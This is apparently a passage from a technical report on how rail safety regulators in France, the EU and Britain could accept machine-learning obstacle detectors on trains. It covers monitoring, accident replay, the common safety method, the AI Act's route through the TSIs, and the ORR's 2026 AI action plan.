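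Accident records would be slow to reveal a decline in a detector's accuracy. At the rate estimated from the Serbian survey, a fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would encounter about 100 people in danger annually. A detector that misses 1 per cent of them would fail about once a year, or about twice if its miss rate doubled, and it would take several years to distinguish that increase from chance. The operator would therefore have to watch for earlier signs, such as darker pictures or falling confidence scores, and would need separate evidence that these signs precede a loss of accuracy. safe.trAIn had no such evidence for data drift.

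### Replaying an accident

French railways report more than 20,000 safety events to EPSF each year, and investigators use them to find safeguards that failed or were missing. The authority therefore requires that investigators be able to reproduce what a learned component did in an incident. To do this, they need the component as it was at the time and the data it received.

To meet the first of these needs, EPSF currently concludes that learning must be frozen before the train enters service, because a model that kept adjusting its weights on the line would have changed by the time investigators examined it. The supplier can still release retrained versions, provided someone keeps the old ones and records which train carried which version.

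The volume of data is a larger problem. A camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels that takes ten colour pictures a second produces about 62 megabytes a second without compression, or 224 gigabytes an hour. Compression reduces this greatly but changes the pixels slightly, so the network's output may differ in the replay. Recording only the reduced pictures that enter the network also saves space, but it would hide a fault in the software that reduced them. EPSF asks the applicant to choose the recording point and justify it.

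A recorder that overwrites itself every ten minutes would need about 37 gigabytes per camera. It would preserve footage of a collision, since somebody would stop the recording afterwards, but it would lose most near misses. If a driverless train fails to detect a person who jumps clear, nobody on board knows to save the footage.

### People who can question the answer

EPSF's last condition is that people have the skills and tools to examine a model's output critically. It distinguishes three situations by the time available:

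- A specialist team analysing an event can take weeks and call in outside experts.
- After an accident, somebody must decide quickly whether the model may be to blame and whether to suspend all identical equipment.
- An operator whom the model advises during operation may have only seconds.

The authority wants local explicability for all of them, meaning that somebody can explain a particular result, even if nobody can explain the model as a whole. An operator also needs another source of information to confirm or reject the model's advice, and regular reminders that the system makes mistakes.

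EPSF recognises that this does not help with a false negative, because a person cannot question a warning that was never given. That limits what an operator can contribute in a project such as RemODtrAIn, unless the operator also watches the track independently of the detector.

### The EU's common safety method

In the EU, the formal route to accepting a new risk is the common safety method, laid down in Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. Its hourly design targets are only one part of a longer procedure. The organisation that wants to make the change, called the proposer, follows these steps:

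1. It decides whether the change affects safety. If it does not, the procedure ends.
2. It judges whether the change is significant. If not, it keeps a record of its reasons.
3. For a significant change, it defines the system, identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable.
4. It demonstrates that the system meets the resulting safety requirements.
5. An independent assessment body examines the process and its results and writes a report.
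6. The proposer declares that all identified hazards are under control.

Six criteria help decide whether a change is significant: the worst credible consequence of a failure, the novelty of the change, its complexity, how hard it is to monitor, how hard it is to reverse, and its combined effect with recent smaller changes. Bosch's detector ran in shadow mode and could not influence the Stuttgart train, so there was little to assess beyond the mounting of the equipment. A learned speed controller under ATP is new, but ATP limits the consequences of a failure, so a proposer might be able to defend classing the change as not significant. A learned detector that takes over the driver's job of looking ahead is clearly a significant change, because its failure can kill, it is new to railways, and its accuracy in service is hard to observe.

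The proposer can accept a risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that already has an acceptable safety record, or estimating the risk explicitly. It may use different methods for different hazards of the same train.

A code of practice must be widely recognised in the railway sector and relevant to the hazard. EN 50716 can be used for the conventional software around a learned detector, but it has no approved method for the learned part. ISO/IEC's technical report contains methods for the learned part but is not widely recognised in the sector. Tagiew and Balaji proposed the human driver as the reference system for comparison, but an assessor could object that a driver is not a technical system and has no interfaces comparable to a detector's. No driverless main-line train with a learned detector has a service record to compare with.

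Explicit risk estimation is therefore the remaining option for most of the detector's hazards. EPSF considers it especially useful for disruptive innovations. ATO-RISK combined such estimates with existing rules.

With explicit estimation, the supplier can choose the method, but the regulation requires results accurate enough to support a decision. The calculation for the redundant freight train detector would have trouble meeting this requirement because its result depends heavily on the assumed share of common-cause failures. A measured miss rate for the complete detector would be easier to defend.

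French policy also applies the principle of non-regression, under which a change must not lower the overall safety of the railway. The EU method lets a proposer use a target weaker than the harmonised ones if the existing national safety level is maintained, and EPSF concludes that maintaining this level is the minimum. A detector that performed only as well as a driver might barely satisfy the principle, provided that removing the driver made nothing else worse.

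The assessment body must be independent of the design and operation it assesses, a condition TÜV Rheinland did not meet in safe.trAIn. The proposer may disagree with parts of the assessment body's report but has to justify this in writing, and the authority can then draw its own conclusions. Other countries normally have to recognise the report, but only if the system will run in the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. A detector assessed on a line in southern Spain would be unlikely to meet this condition in northern Sweden in winter.

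### The AI Act and trains

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by one of the product laws listed in the Act and needs third-party assessment. An obstacle detector on a main-line train would normally be high-risk, because the list includes Directive (EU) 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system.

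The list has two parts, however, and they work differently. Makers of products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The rail directive is in Section B, with the laws on cars, aircraft and marine equipment. For Section B products, Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024 applies only these provisions:

- Article 6(1), which classifies the system as high-risk
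- Articles 102 to 109, which amend the product laws themselves
- Article 112, under which the European Commission reviews the Act
- Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes, but only once the high-risk requirements are part of the product law

Article 106 of the Act amends the rail directive so that the Commission must take into account the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 when it adopts rules on AI safety components under the directive. These rules are chiefly the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), the detailed EU requirements for trains and lines.

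A learned obstacle detector on a main-line train therefore has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements only as far as the Commission writes them into the TSIs, which the rail directive makes binding. The wording "take into account" also leaves the Commission room to adapt the requirements. In October 2023, EPSF found no requirements on machine learning in the TSIs or the French national rules. This route does not cover metros and trams, which are outside the rail directive.

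Articles 8 to 15 resemble EPSF's conditions in places, as the comparison shows.

| EPSF's condition | Closest requirement in the AI Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated accuracy for each output | Representative data (Article 10), appropriate accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | EPSF ties the accuracy to a hazard frequency |
| Monitoring after entry into service | Risk management throughout the life cycle (Article 9) | EPSF asks specifically about a decline in accuracy |
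| Reproducible behaviour after an incident | Automatic logs (Article 12) | A log of events need not contain the pictures for a replay |
| People able to examine an output | Information for users (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14) | EPSF also includes accident investigators |

Human oversight would need the most adaptation. The Act's requirement is designed for a person who can follow the system's operation and intervene. At GoA 4 nobody on board can do this, and at 120 km/h or more the train would usually be past an obstacle before control centre staff had understood the image. The Commission would have to decide whether a remote operator who authorises the restart, as in AutomatedTrain, is enough. None of the eight articles gives a permitted miss rate, so a TSI that copied them all would still not set the detector's integrity level.

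The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's report on its entry into force on 27 July. The postponement gives train suppliers no extra time, because those duties did not apply directly to trains. The Omnibus also changed other provisions, so a supplier relying on Article 2(2) would need to check the amended text.

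### Britain keeps its existing rules

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates railway safety in Great Britain, applies existing law to AI and prefers not to write special rules for it. In January 2026 three government ministers asked ORR how it would enable safe innovation with AI. ORR answered in its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), dated 29 May. It says that its role is not to regulate AI itself, but it wants AI in regulated activities to be transparent, governable and auditable.

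British railway safety law includes the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, known as ROGS, and Britain's version of the common safety method. The three ways of accepting a risk would therefore be much the same for a British supplier of a learned detector as for one in France. The EU AI Act does not apply in Britain.

| Action in the plan | Target date |
|---|---|
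| Publish a digital safety strategy and a chapter on the risks of digital systems | September 2026 |
| Use AI to analyse monitoring data and passenger complaints | September 2026 |
| Update guidance on applying ROGS and the common safety method to digital technology, including AI | December 2026 |
| Study barriers to publishing data, and whether anonymised or synthetic data could help | December 2026 |
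| Report on the use of AI in the authorisation process | March 2027 |
| Report on sandboxes and other new regulatory methods | March 2027 |

The guidance due in December probably matters most for a safety case. ORR plans to use it to explain how present duties apply to AI and to point to new standards and case studies, because a review of ROGS found that many in the industry did not know about the standards and guidance already available. The report on authorisation covers applicants' use of AI to produce evidence, assessors' use of AI to evaluate it, and ORR's own use of such tools. Despite its title, it does not deal with learned functions on the train.

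ORR also wants to learn from industry trials, including those in asset management, timetable generation and network operations. These examples are unlikely to set a precedent for train protection or obstacle detection, because none of them involves either function.

In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail* (2026), the Office of Rail and Road promised the digital safety strategy by the end of September. Under the planned strategy, it would expect railways to manage digital risks, including those from AI, within their safety management systems in the same way as other risks. It would also ask manufacturers and railway operators to cooperate more closely. Cooperation matters for a learned detector because the relevant information is split between the supplier, who knows the training data, and the operator, who knows when the windscreen was changed.

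The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) hired consultants to help draft the strategy. Its *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) asked for principles consistent with EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716, and for robust assurance of AI in both safety-critical and other uses. The contract was worth at most £25,000 and allowed about ten weeks for a review of incidents, a draft strategy and the risk chapter, so the consultants could hardly have developed a new method for assessing neural networks. The plan and the tender only describe ORR's intentions, and a supplier needs the strategy's final wording.

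The incidents that ORR cites in the tender involved conventional systems. In 2017 four trains ran on the Cambrian line in Wales while the signalling failed to show the temporary speed restrictions in force. In August 2019 a drop in power supply frequency triggered safety systems that left 31 trains stranded. Such failures can occur without machine learning, which supports ORR's decision to treat AI as part of digital safety. But engineers could trace and correct the causes in those systems, whereas retraining a neural network gives no assurance that the cause of a fault has been found or corrected.

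In signalling, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) oversees software integrity mainly when it authorises equipment into service, and it can use its enforcement powers afterwards. A supplier with an unusual safety argument therefore has good reason to approach ORR early. The plan mentions earlier dialogue and assurance pilots as alternatives to a formal sandbox.

### Can a model that nobody can explain be accepted?

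The law does not rule out a model that nobody can explain, although EPSF wants local explicability, the AI Act has a transparency article and EN 50716 has traceability rules. Under the common safety method, the proposer must identify the hazards, show that the risks are acceptable and let an independent body examine the evidence. A statistical demonstration can satisfy these requirements without explaining why the network recognised a particular person, and EPSF staff expect the demonstration to be partly statistical.

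The AI Act's transparency requirement is that users can interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, which does not require an explanation of the system's weights. For trains, even this requirement depends on a future technical specification for interoperability (TSI).

The claim is strongest at SIL 3 and SIL 4, where EN 50716 makes traceability mandatory. But local explicability would not provide that traceability, because an engineer might show convincingly that the network found a person by the outline of the head and shoulders and still be unable to trace the requirement to particular weights. Conformity with a harmonised standard is also normally just one way to show compliance with EU law, although contracts and TSIs can make particular standards compulsory. Anyone who departs from the standard must persuade the assessor without its presumption of conformity, which would be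 very hard at SIL 4.

In France, EPSF's condition is a position in a discussion note, and how strict it is depends on what counts as an explanation. Suppose a train hits a person in a dark coat at dusk. Investigators who have the frozen model and the recorded pictures can brighten the coat, remove the background or move the person, and rerun the network each time. If it detects the person once the coat is lighter, low contrast is a likely cause. This gives the investigators a local explanation that they can test on other recordings, without reading the network's weights. The method can mislead, because one alteration may change several things at once, but an assessor can repeat it. Heat maps, which TÜV Rheinland found highly subjective, are harder to check.

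In practice, recording input data matters more than choosing an explainable type of model. Without the camera images, investigators could not tell a weakness in the network from a dirty lens. Identical trains all use the same network weights, so a cautious authority would probably suspend the whole fleet until investigators found the cause.
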